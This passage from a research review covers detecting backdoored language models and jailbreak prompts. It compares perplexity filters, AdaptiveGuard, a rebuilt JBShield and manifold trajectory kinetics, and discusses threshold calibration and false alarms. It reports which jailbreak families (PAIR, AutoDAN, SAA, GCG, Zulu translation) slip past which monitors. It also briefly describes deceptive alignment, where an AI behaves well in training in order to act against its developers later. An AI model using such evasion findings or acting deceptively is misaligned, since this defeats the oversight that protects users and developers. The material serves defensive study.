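| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, complex | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

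Functional attribution also kept its accuracy on a model whose training had made its activations less revealing, though that training had not targeted functional attribution.

These backdoors may be easier to catch than ones that produce ordinary answers, because the method measures the loss on the model's own reply and every triggered reply was the same hostile sentence. A simple text filter could have found it. The perfect result on Alice's and Bob's sums is more relevant to backdoors with ordinary answers, since both characters answer only "true" or "false". But that test used only one name for each character and questions of the same difficulty as the trusted ones, so it was easier than Johnston and colleagues' test, which had unfamiliar names and harder questions. The sums test also used the version of the method that compares all the test examples with one another.

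### Cost and trusted examples

Functional attribution is slow because it has to run the model on every input after every change of weights. On one H100, a data-centre processor, it took about 12 seconds per example with Gemma and 26 with Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds with Gemma. At 12 seconds each, a million prompts a day would need about 139 H100s running constantly. For image classifiers, it took 0.12 seconds per picture. Using only 250 changes of weights reduced this to about 0.015 seconds and was nearly as effective in one test.

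Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based detector first and sending only suspicious inputs to the slower method. But this combination can catch only the attacks that the first detector flags. The Mahalanobis score was little better than chance on the complex trigger, so the defender would have to send most of the traffic to the slower method to avoid missing attacks.

The method needs few trusted examples for comparison. On one CIFAR-10 backdoor, 50 trusted images gave an AUROC of 0.988. The method also needs clean examples to guide the weight changes. The language-model experiments used 4,096 clean examples and 313 trusted ones.

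Finding trusted examples may be harder than one would expect from the numbers, because the defender has to trust the model's reasons as well as its answers. A defender who checked only the answers could accept Bob's reply about Tokyo as a normal example. In the CIFAR-10 test, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5 percent of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack, but it barely changed when they contained a different trigger.

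### Whether planted backdoors are a good substitute

Researchers use backdoors partly because they know which inputs activate the abnormal mechanism. Many are ultimately concerned with behaviour that nobody planted, such as deceptive alignment, in which an AI system would behave well in training so that it could act against its developers' wishes later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the two. Both kinds of model behave normally on most inputs and differently on a few, but deceptive alignment would come from ordinary training rather than from an attacker.

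ARC studied the analogy through a game. An attacker chooses a normal model, receives a randomly selected trigger, and then builds a second model that behaves differently from the first on the trigger but on few other inputs. The defender receives either the normal model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to tell which. One solution is to train several new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs and let them vote on the answer to the input the defender received. The new models will rarely have seen the trigger, so they should vote for the normal answer, and a disagreement with the suspect model exposes the backdoor.

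This solution works because the trigger is random. A deceptive system would instead choose when to misbehave by reasoning about whether anyone could stop it, and new models trained from scratch might learn to do the same. ARC therefore concludes that the solution seems to exploit a flaw in the analogy.

The argument about flat directions has a similar gap. An attacker adds a backdoor to a model that already works, so the backdoor can occupy weights that normal behaviour hardly uses, but misbehaviour that arises in training might use the same weights as everything else the model does. Christiano acknowledges that honest and deceptive answers could involve the same parts of a model, but hopes that different mechanisms would still explain how the answers vary. A sceptic could reply that if a system had always behaved well in order to gain power, it would still be acting for that reason when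 it began to misbehave.

Even among planted behaviours, a detection method that works on one doesn't always work on another. Johnston and colleagues modelled their misconception probe on probes that had worked well on language models with planted backdoors, but its average AUROC on quirky models was only 0.642.

Christiano proposes testing detectors on mechanisms that models acquire naturally. For example, a model may write a story character who gets a fact wrong because the model lacks the correct information, or because it has that information but predicts that the character doesn't. Tests on unfamiliar images also involve no planted mechanism, and functional attribution no longer performs best on them. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, the version that scores images one at a time had an AUROC of 0.865 on images similar to the training data and 0.904 on very different ones. Nearest-neighbour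 distance, which takes much less computation, reached 0.906 and 0.930.

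## Detecting unfamiliar jailbreaks of language models

Many companies screen the prompts to a chatbot with a separate classifier trained on unsafe requests. Such a classifier can miss a familiar request in an unfamiliar form. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, gave Llama Guard, a widely used screening model from Meta, 100 unsafe prompts in plain language, and it caught 72 percent of them. When they disguised the same requests, it caught 50 percent with a template of innocent-looking instructions, 20 percent with the requests embedded in program code, and 12 percent with Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits.

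An anomaly detector might flag a disguised jailbreak, but only if the defender can define a normal prompt. For a toll-road company's chatbot, a normal prompt might be text to which a language model assigns high probability, a question on a familiar topic such as an invoice, or anything that produces familiar activations inside the chatbot. A prompt can meet one of these definitions and fail another. For example, a request for a cake recipe is probable text on an unfamiliar topic. A jailbreak written as a fluent story about an invoice might meet the first two definitions and still produce unusual activations.

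### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text x of t tokens,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) Σ_i ln p(x_i | x₁, …, x_{i−1}))

If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Replacing the last token with a random string that has a probability of 0.0001 raises the perplexity to about 28.

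*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports perplexities from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237, and "This film is goodd" 1,045. Adding one letter raises the perplexity much more than reversing the meaning does.

A perplexity filter suits attacks that produce strange text. The best known is GCG, a 2023 method that automatically searches for a suffix to add to a harmful request so that the model answers it. These suffixes are mostly nonsense to a human reader. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated about 1,400 prompts with such suffixes and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90 percent scored above 1,000. Jailbreaks that people had written by hand scored about the same as ordinary text because they used ordinary language.

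Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. The suffix attacks were longer because each included a complete request as well as a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. In the test, it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks and none of the 23 hand-written jailbreaks. The classifier had learned from other GCG prompts, so its success doesn't show that it would catch attacks made with a new method.

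Averaging over the whole prompt can also hide a short suffix. Suppose a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens with an average −ln p of 3, followed by ten nonsense tokens with an average of 9. The overall average is 3.6, which gives a perplexity of 37, compared with 20 for the ordinary tokens and about 8,100 for the nonsense tokens. A windowed filter divides the prompt into short stretches and flags the prompt if any stretch's perplexity is too high.

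Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both filters on five models, with windows of ten tokens. The plain filter missed at most 1 percent of GCG prompts and the windowed one missed none. On average, the plain filter wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of ordinary instructions and the windowed one 8.9 percent, whose rate ranged from 2.5 to 16 percent depending on the model. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plain harmful requests, which did not limit false alarms to a chosen rate. They considered the false-alarm rate too high for refusing prompts outright, and suggested passing flagged prompts to a further defence, such as a program that paraphrases them.

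Google found the same difference with its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text.

### AdaptiveGuard and unfamiliar requests

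AdaptiveGuard compares a prompt with familiar requests instead of measuring how likely the text is. Yang and colleagues developed it with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose Australian customers use a chatbot. They trained GPT-2 to label prompts safe or unsafe, using 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe examples, all under 100 characters to match the typical length of customers' questions. They also trained it on 17,176 jailbreaks as auxiliary outliers, so that it would score normal and unusual prompts differently.

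As in Lee and colleagues' image detector, the anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance from the input's feature vector to the nearest class mean. The classes here are "safe" and "unsafe", and the feature vector is the average of the token vectors in the network's second-to-last layer. The detector flags a prompt if its score exceeds the 99th percentile of the training prompts' scores. A plainly worded dangerous request lies close to the "unsafe" mean, so the anomaly detector does not flag it and the classifier has to block it.

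To test the detector, Yang and colleagues disguised 1,050 unsafe requests with ten jailbreak methods, including role-play, ciphers, program code and translation into Zulu. The familiar prompts were 314 safe and 640 unsafe requests in plain language. The detector flagged 95.5 percent of the jailbreaks, and 96.8 percent of its flags were correct, for an F1 score of 96.1 percent. It did better than three alternatives, which used the classifier's confidence, a likelihood ratio and disagreement among several predictions.

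These figures imply about 33 false alarms among the 954 familiar prompts, or 3.5 percent, but a threshold at the 99th percentile should give about 1 percent. One likely reason for the higher rate is that the threshold was set on the training prompts instead of separate calibration data.

The test doesn't separate attacks from novelty, because every unfamiliar prompt in it was an attack. The results don't show whether the detector would also flag harmless but unusual prompts from a customer, such as a question about an invoice in Zulu, an error message full of code, or a long complaint. Length may explain part of the detector's success, since several of the jailbreak methods surround a request with a long template and the training prompts were all short. A fairer test would include harmless requests disguised in the same ten ways. Because training included jailbreaks, it is also harder to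 tell how new the test methods were to the network.

AdaptiveGuard learns from the prompts it flags by updating a small set of added parameters. It leaves the rest of the network unchanged to preserve more of its earlier training. The experiments used half or nearly half of the detected jailbreaks of each type for updates and 50 for testing. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate on a new jailbreak method, compared with four for Llama Guard. After updating, AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on familiar prompts was 85 percent, against 80 percent for the larger Llama Guard.

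Yang and colleagues also updated one copy on all ten methods in turn. When trained on all the available examples, it caught every test jailbreak. When training on each method stopped at a detection rate of 95 percent, the final average was 98 percent, with 86 percent for Base64 and 92 percent for Zulu. They describe testing each method after the updates for that method, so it is unclear how well the final copy would recognise jailbreaks from the earlier methods.

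The updates used only the 992 flagged prompts that were actual jailbreaks. In deployment, the flagged prompts would include false alarms, and a system that labelled them all "unsafe" could learn to block Zulu-speaking customers. Someone would have to check the labels first, so adaptation would take longer than the count of two updates suggests.

### The rebuilt JBShield detector

AdaptiveGuard examines a prompt with its own small network. Other detectors read the activations of the chatbot they protect, which may show how the chatbot has interpreted a disguised request. JBShield (2025) looks for a "toxic" concept and a "jailbreak" concept in these activations and flags a prompt only if it finds both. It measures each concept at a single layer and needs examples of the jailbreak method it is meant to detect.

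Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found that this design fails against attackers who know about it, and proposed a Mahalanobis outlier detector instead. It uses the refusal direction, a direction in a chat model's activations that earlier research had linked to whether the model refuses. The detector works as follows:

1. At layers 18, 25 and 32, find the refusal direction by taking the difference between the mean activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.
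2. For a new prompt, compute the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations at each of the last five tokens. Three layers and five tokens give 15 numbers, which serve as the prompt's fingerprint.
3. Measure the Mahalanobis distance from the fingerprint to the harmless cluster and to the harmful cluster, and keep the smaller distance.
4. Flag the prompt if this distance exceeds the 95th percentile for the reference prompts.

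In the model that Derya and Sunar tested, harmless prompts usually had positive similarities at the first two layers, while harmful prompts had negative ones throughout. The jailbreaks they studied lay near zero, in a gap between the two clusters. Suppose, to simplify, that the fingerprint is a single number, with a mean of 0.2 for harmless prompts and −0.2 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 0.03 for both. A jailbreak at 0.02 is 6 standard deviations from the harmless mean and about 7.3 from the harmful one, so its score, the distance to the nearer mean, is 6. A harmless prompt at 0.24 scores 1.3. A detector that measured only resemblance to harmful prompts would rate the jailbreak as less suspicious than an openly harmful request.

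In the main test, the detector had an AUROC of 0.99 on 164 jailbreaks built to defeat JBShield. It caught all of them at a false-positive rate of 5 percent and 81 percent of them at 1 percent. The test contained only 200 normal prompts, so a rate of 1 percent means two false alarms. Derya and Sunar had also studied this attack when they designed the fingerprint, so their test on nine standard jailbreak methods, with 50 prompts each, is better evidence about unfamiliar attacks. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught, with the new detector set to a 5 percent false-positive rate.

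| Jailbreak method | JBShield | Rebuilt detector |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 encoding | 97% | 100% |
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| DrAttack, which splits a request into parts | 97% | 100% |
| Puzzler, which gives indirect clues | 99% | 100% |
| SAA, a template with a suffix | 100% | 100% |
| IJP, jailbreaks collected from the internet | 91% | 96% |
| GCG, a machine-made suffix | 98% | 88% |
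| AutoDAN, machine-improved templates | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR, rewriting by another language model | 77% | 58% |

JBShield had an advantage because it learned from examples of each method, whereas the rebuilt detector used no jailbreaks as reference data. The weakest result is again for fluent text. PAIR has a language model rewrite a request until it succeeds, and Derya and Sunar report that the resulting prompts produce activations close to those of harmless prompts. They suggest combining the detector with an analysis of the prompt's meaning.

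With only 20 reference prompts of each kind, the detector can catch at least 97 percent of the jailbreaks in the main test. All the results come from one model, Llama 3 8B, and other models would need a new choice of layers. The reference data also stay fixed, so the defender may have to rebuild the clusters as users' prompts change.

### Manifold trajectory kinetics

A fingerprint from three layers can miss a change elsewhere in the model. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) follow a prompt through every layer and record which reference prompts surround it at each one. They expect a benign prompt to stay among benign prompts. A jailbreak should resemble openly malicious requests in some layers and then move towards the benign ones, since the model eventually answers it.

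The reference data are 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. The malicious ones are plain harmful requests, so the method uses no jailbreaks. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt, using the activations at the last token, and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues write this average for k benign neighbours as

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ_j m_j

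where m_j is the number of malicious prompts that rank ahead of the j-th nearest benign one. With k = 3, suppose the nearest prompts are benign, benign, malicious and benign. The benign ranks are 1, 2 and 4, and r is about 2.3. If the order is malicious, malicious, benign, malicious, benign, benign, the ranks are 3, 5 and 6, and r is about 4.7. Only the order matters, so the numbers stay comparable between layers even if distances in one layer are much larger than in another.

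Each prompt now has a list of numbers, one per layer. An isolation forest trained on the lists from benign prompts flags a new prompt if its list is easy to separate from theirs.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four models with seven or eight billion parameters and ten types of jailbreak. Its AUROC averaged 0.940, and it had the best result of the eight detectors compared in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and jailbreak. It detected fluent attacks better than the previous results might suggest, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.98 against PAIR. A version for models that also accept images averaged 0.940 on one such model and 0.924 on another.

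Zhang and colleagues also tested for false alarms on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. With its threshold set to flag 5 percent of ordinary prompts, their detector flagged 2 percent of these harmless but alarming prompts and caught 95 percent of GCG attacks. SelfDefend, which uses another language model to judge the prompt, flagged 55 percent of the harmless prompts. Part of this difference comes from the detector's reference data, because a quarter of its benign prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts. When SelfDefend was given similar examples, its false alarms fell to 26 percent. Most of the other detectors also raised fewer false alarms after this change, but they caught fewer attacks.

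This is a step towards separating attacks from unusual but harmless inputs, which the AdaptiveGuard test did not attempt, but it covers only one kind of unusual input. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated harmless prompts, such as sarcasm or role-play, could still cause false alarms.

Detection falls sharply when the defender allows few false alarms. The next table gives the share of GCG attacks caught. HiddenDetect compares activations with a refusal direction, and HSF is a small classifier that reads the last layer.

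| Detector | 0.1% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSF | 12% | 19% | 31% |
| HiddenDetect | 3% | 52% | 83% |
| Manifold trajectory kinetics | 19% | 74% | 93% |

For a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, the rate in the first column would produce 1,000 false alarms a day, and the rate in the last would produce 50,000. These rates also depend on the prompts used to set the threshold. In Tehabsim and colleagues' re-evaluation, thresholds meant to give 5 percent false alarms on curated prompts gave about 12 to 27 percent on real users' prompts.

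The method's performance also depends on its reference prompts. Reducing them from 800 to 200 of each kind lowered the average AUROC from 0.938 to 0.838 in a test with three attacks, and replacing them with prompts from other collections gave an average of 0.880. The method's central assumption is that jailbreaks follow a different path through the layers from benign prompts. Zhang and colleagues concede that a future attack might stay close to benign prompts in every layer and still obtain a harmful answer. Earlier work had shown that attackers can evade other monitors that read activations.

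### How companies look for new misuse

A company can also look for new misuse after the fact, by searching for patterns across many conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to study how people use its Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) explains that Clio first extracts facts about each conversation, such as its topic and number of exchanges. It then groups similar conversations, gives each group a title and summary, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that human analysts can explore. A group titled "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails", for example, would attract their attention. The system is meant to leave out personal details before it forms the groups.

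Anthropic used Clio to find coordinated misuse that no single conversation revealed, and to watch for what the paper calls "unknown unknowns" when launching new abilities. This complements a trained classifier, which needs examples of what to look for. According to Axios, analysts judge a group of conversations by its description, so an odd but harmless use need not count as an attack. The approach works best when many conversations share a pattern, because a single attempt at a new jailbreak might go unnoticed in a larger group.

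Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is less specific about methods. It covers operations, from fraud to surveillance, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes these as the most notable and novel cases and says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. In one case, a group linked to Russian espionage used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product recognised it. Anthropic warns that this could quickly defeat fixed detection rules, which is an argument against relying on signatures alone.

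Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as the ways such cases come to light. Investigators then review the activity and, where the evidence allows, work out who is responsible. A tip from a partner can expose an operation whose prompts all look ordinary, so discovering a new kind of misuse is not in itself evidence that an anomaly detector works. The list doesn't show how many of the new cases the detection tools found first, or whether those tools measured departure from normal use or matched known patterns.

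## Thresholds, false alarms and the choice of normal data

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts a day and 100 of them are jailbreaks. A detector that catches 40 percent of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal prompts will flag 40 jailbreaks and 9,999 normal prompts, so about one in 250 flagged prompts will be a jailbreak.

### Base rates

Statisticians call the share of attacks in the traffic the base rate. If the base rate is π, the true-positive rate is t and the false-positive rate is f, the share of flags that are real attacks is

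πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

In the example, π is 0.0001 and the formula gives 0.4 percent. Catching every jailbreak would raise this only to 1 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent, with detection still at 40 percent, would raise it to 29 percent, because false alarms would fall from 9,999 to about 100.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) shows that when computer break-ins are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, with two daily break-ins that each leave traces in about ten records. If the detector flagged all 20 of those records and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be, and Axelsson expected that the network's only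 security officer would have stopped paying attention to them. Guards likewise become lax about a building's alarm system in the daytime, when it often goes off by mistake.

The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as one case. An AI agent may take many steps to finish a task, and a monitor may check each step. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a harmless task with ten independent checks, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 20 checks the chance is 64 percent. In practice the checks on one task are probably not independent, so the defender has to measure the false-alarm rate per task instead of calculating it from the rate per check.

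Researchers had published many anomaly detectors for network security, but few organisations used them, although machine learning was doing well in other fields. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave several reasons, including false alarms. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. Mistakes also do more harm in security. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, while each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed break-in can do serious damage. Normal network traffic varies so much that unusual events are common, and an alarm that only reports a departure from normal leaves the operator to work out what it means. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to look for narrower kinds of attack and to learn in detail why a detector succeeds or fails.

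### Thresholds from curated prompts

A defender who sets a false-alarm limit of 5 percent still has to find a threshold that stays within it. Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether thresholds set on tidy research data stay within the limit on real users' prompts. They used four chat models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, with seven or eight billion parameters each) and four detectors that read a model's internal signals: manifold trajectory kinetics, HiddenDetect, GradSafe (which compares gradients) and a linear probe (a simple classifier of activations). For comparison, they also tested windowed perplexity, which uses only the text. The attacker was oblivious and sent published jailbreaks from twelve families.

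Each detector's threshold was set on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to flag 5 percent of normal prompts. False alarms were then measured on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold trajectory kinetics | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
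| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, a second collection from real users, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5 percent in 19 of the 20 combinations. A threshold set from only 200 prompts can miss its target by chance, but chance alone would rarely produce a rate above about 9 percent. Thresholds set from equally small samples of ToxicChat also gave fewer false alarms, so the source of the calibration prompts mattered more than their number.

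This is partly because the reference data for manifold trajectory kinetics and the linear probe also includes Dolly prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues used no prompt for both reference and calibration, but the calibration prompts from Dolly still resembled those in the reference data, so they received low scores and pulled the threshold down. Keeping calibration data separate from reference data is therefore not enough if both come from the same collection and the live traffic does not.

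Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead brought the false alarm rate of manifold trajectory kinetics back to between 3.2 and 5.4 percent, but it also lowered detection. On Llama 2, the method's average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5 to 57.0 percent. Much of the earlier detection had come from flagging too many prompts of every kind.

Real users' prompts are a better but still imperfect guide. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers set the thresholds of two jailbreak classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat prompts. The two systems refused 0.07 and 0.04 percent of the company's actual traffic, so in this case WildChat overestimated the refusal rate.

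The defender also needs enough calibration data. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent normal cases to be 95 percent confident that a threshold keeps false alarms at or below 5 percent. If the threshold's true false-alarm rate were 5 percent, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 59 cases would be 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5 percent. By the same formula, a limit of 1 percent requires 299 cases and a limit of 0.1 percent requires 2,995. In one test, on agents that operate business software through a browser, Gao had only 23 independent normal cases and set no threshold.

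This confidence also depends on future cases resembling the calibration cases. In another of Gao's tests, three monitors predicted whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Even with 100 calibration cases, thresholds meant to keep false alarms within 10 percent produced rates of 18.7 to 20.0 percent on the test cases.

### High AUROC with almost no detection

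With thresholds set on real prompts, some families of jailbreak went almost undetected. One was SAA, which combines a fixed template with a suffix. Manifold trajectory kinetics detected SAA on Llama 3 with an AUROC of 0.918, which most papers would report as a good result. At the 5 percent threshold, however, it caught only 0.2 percent of the SAA prompts.

A sketch of two score distributions shows how both figures can be correct. Suppose 1,000 normal prompts and 1,000 attacks have these scores:

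| Score | Normal prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 920 | 0 |
| 6 to 7 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 8 to 10 | 80 | 0 |

Every attack scores higher than 920 of the 1,000 normal prompts and lower than the other 80, so the AUROC is 0.92. A limit of 5 percent allows only 50 false alarms, so the threshold has to lie among the scores of those 80 prompts, above every attack, and the detector catches no attacks. With a limit of 8 percent, the threshold could drop to 5 and the detector would catch every attack.

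The real scores on Llama 2 behaved much like this. Detection of SAA rose from 11.4 to 100 percent when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4 to 7.6 percent. If the scores of attacks and normal prompts had followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.918 would have meant detecting about 63 percent of attacks at a 5 percent false-positive rate. People who read an AUROC above 0.9 as good protection may be assuming curves like these.

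Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether the SAA prompts' scores bunch together because the prompts in the original collection all make the same request. They put 850 different requests into the same kind of prompt, and the detector still caught only 0.7 percent of them on Llama 3.

Other attack families had the same problem on other models. On Mistral, the detector caught every SAA prompt but only 10.8 percent of AutoDAN prompts, despite an AUROC of 0.925. On Llama 2, it caught 3.4 percent of requests translated into Zulu, despite an AUROC of 0.902. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20 percent. A better threshold might help in these cases, but it would not help HiddenDetect against SAA on Llama 3, where the AUROC was 0.09 and nearly all normal prompts scored as more suspicious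 than the attacks.

Gao found a similar gap in the test with hidden instructions. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 when it scored the agent's attempts individually, but at its 5 percent threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had followed the instructions at least once in up to ten attempts.

A change can lower a monitor's AUROC but improve detection at a particular budget. Gao trained a refusal-predicting monitor to concentrate on low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at a 10 percent budget rose from 77.8 to 81.1 percent. The same approach failed at a 5 percent budget, where detection fell from 71.9 to 57.4 percent.

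### Detection at a 1 percent budget

Even a 5 percent false-alarm rate would be far too high for a busy service. The next table gives Tehabsim and colleagues' average detection rates over the twelve families at false-alarm limits of 1 and 5 percent, using thresholds set on real users' prompts.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold trajectory kinetics | 12.5% / 57.0% | 17.4% / 74.2% | 16.0% / 60.8% | 36.9% / 55.4% |
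| Linear probe | 36.3% / 70.5% | 41.6% / 68.3% | 28.6% / 50.6% | 18.8% / 40.3% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% / 69.7% | 20.0% / 64.6% | 17.8% / 35.0% | 21.3% / 41.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% / 48.8% | 1.2% / 8.5% | 0.8% / 9.4% | 26.8% / 52.9% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% / 25.2% | 16.0% / 23.3% | 12.3% / 21.3% | 8.5% / 12.1% |

No internal detector caught more than 41.6 percent of attacks on average at the stricter false-alarm budget, so the 40 percent in the opening example is close to the best result here. Manifold trajectory kinetics on Llama 3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but caught 17.4 percent of attacks. The linear probe had a lower AUROC on that model (0.938) and caught more than twice as many.

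Windowed perplexity did poorly on average, but it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even with false alarms limited to 1 percent. The internal detectors mostly missed those prompts at that limit, so it may be worth running a text filter, which takes little compute, alongside those detectors.

The table isn't a reliable ranking of the detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt HiddenDetect for all the models and GradSafe for three of them. The false-positive rates come from 500 prompts, so 1 percent means five false alarms, and some attack families contained fewer than 50 prompts. The detection rates include all attack prompts, even those that wouldn't have led the model to give a harmful answer. When the researchers checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had called harmful, only three contained harmful content that someone could act on.

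### Changing the reference data

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested how much detection depends on the reference data. For manifold trajectory kinetics, they replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks, rebuilt the detector and set the threshold again. No prompt appeared in both the reference data and the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. The table gives detection rates at a 5 percent budget, averaged over three versions of the reference data.

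| Model | SAA: original | SAA: control | SAA: SAA-like prompts added | Other families: original | Other families: control | Other families: SAA-like prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

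On Llama 3 the new examples raised detection of SAA from 0.2 to 100 percent and lowered the average for the other eleven families by about 6 points. Since the control changed almost nothing, the kind of prompt must have made the difference. A defender might accept that trade-off, because the average over all twelve families rose from 72 to 75 percent. On Mistral the same change made everything worse, and the average fell from 47 to 11 percent. On Llama 2 detection of the other families fell about as much with the control, so the SAA-like prompts may not be the cause there.

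The detector uses neighbouring reference prompts, which helps to explain the gain. On the two Llama models and Vicuna, SAA prompts had even fewer malicious neighbours than benign prompts. Adding SAA-like prompts to the malicious references gave SAA prompts some malicious neighbours. The losses are harder to explain, but the new references may also have changed the scores of normal prompts, which would alter the threshold for every family.

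Small accidents in the reference data can also matter. Three entries in the Llama 2 reference data were formatting errors, and they often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 versions of the reference data, the AUROC against SAA tended to be higher when more of these errors were present (rank correlation 0.83). The errors had little to do with the low detection rate at the 5 percent threshold.

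### Attacks that are new

To improve detection of SAA, Tehabsim and colleagues needed to know what SAA prompts look like. A defender facing a new attack lacks that knowledge, and whether the detector catches the attack may depend on which reference prompts lie nearby. The researchers redrew the reference data at random and kept the test prompts and the rest of the detector fixed. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0 to 100 percent between draws, while average AUROC changed little. One version of the detector can therefore miss entirely a family that another version with the same design catches completely. In a wider test that also varied the test prompts and the isolation forest, every run of the detector caught less than 20 percent of at least one family of 50 or more prompts.

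Adding every known attack to the reference data can make the detector more like a signature system. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports that when known anomalies resembled normal data, training on them improved detection of similar anomalies but could greatly reduce detection of different ones. Training on known anomalies was more useful when they looked very unlike normal data. Jailbreaks written in ordinary language may belong to the first, riskier group.

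In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), a detector trained on unrelated outliers had an AUROC of 0.98 on the full range of anomalies, compared with 0.75 for one trained on a limited selection of the real anomalies.

Another approach is to test what a suspicious prompt does. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that starts from prompts to which a model has given a harmful answer. It separates the jailbreak from the request, combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and counts how many kinds of harmful answer result, so the jailbreak doesn't need to look like earlier ones. Among jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 79 percent of GCG prompts and 51 percent of AutoDAN prompts, while a classifier trained on older, hand-written jailbreaks caught 14 and 10 percent. Because the monitor can only act after a harmful answer exists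 and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of normal prompts, the researchers suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for an analyst.

### Drift in normal use

Even a threshold set on real traffic becomes outdated as people find new uses for a system. A change in prompt length can be enough to make it unreliable. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on ordinary coding prompts padded with whole software projects to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. One probe's false alarm rate rose from 1.0 to 13.6 percent, and another's from 1.1 to 82.1 percent. Both probes score a prompt by its most suspicious parts, and a long prompt has more parts that might look suspicious by chance, just as an agent's long task has more checks that might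 raise a false alarm.

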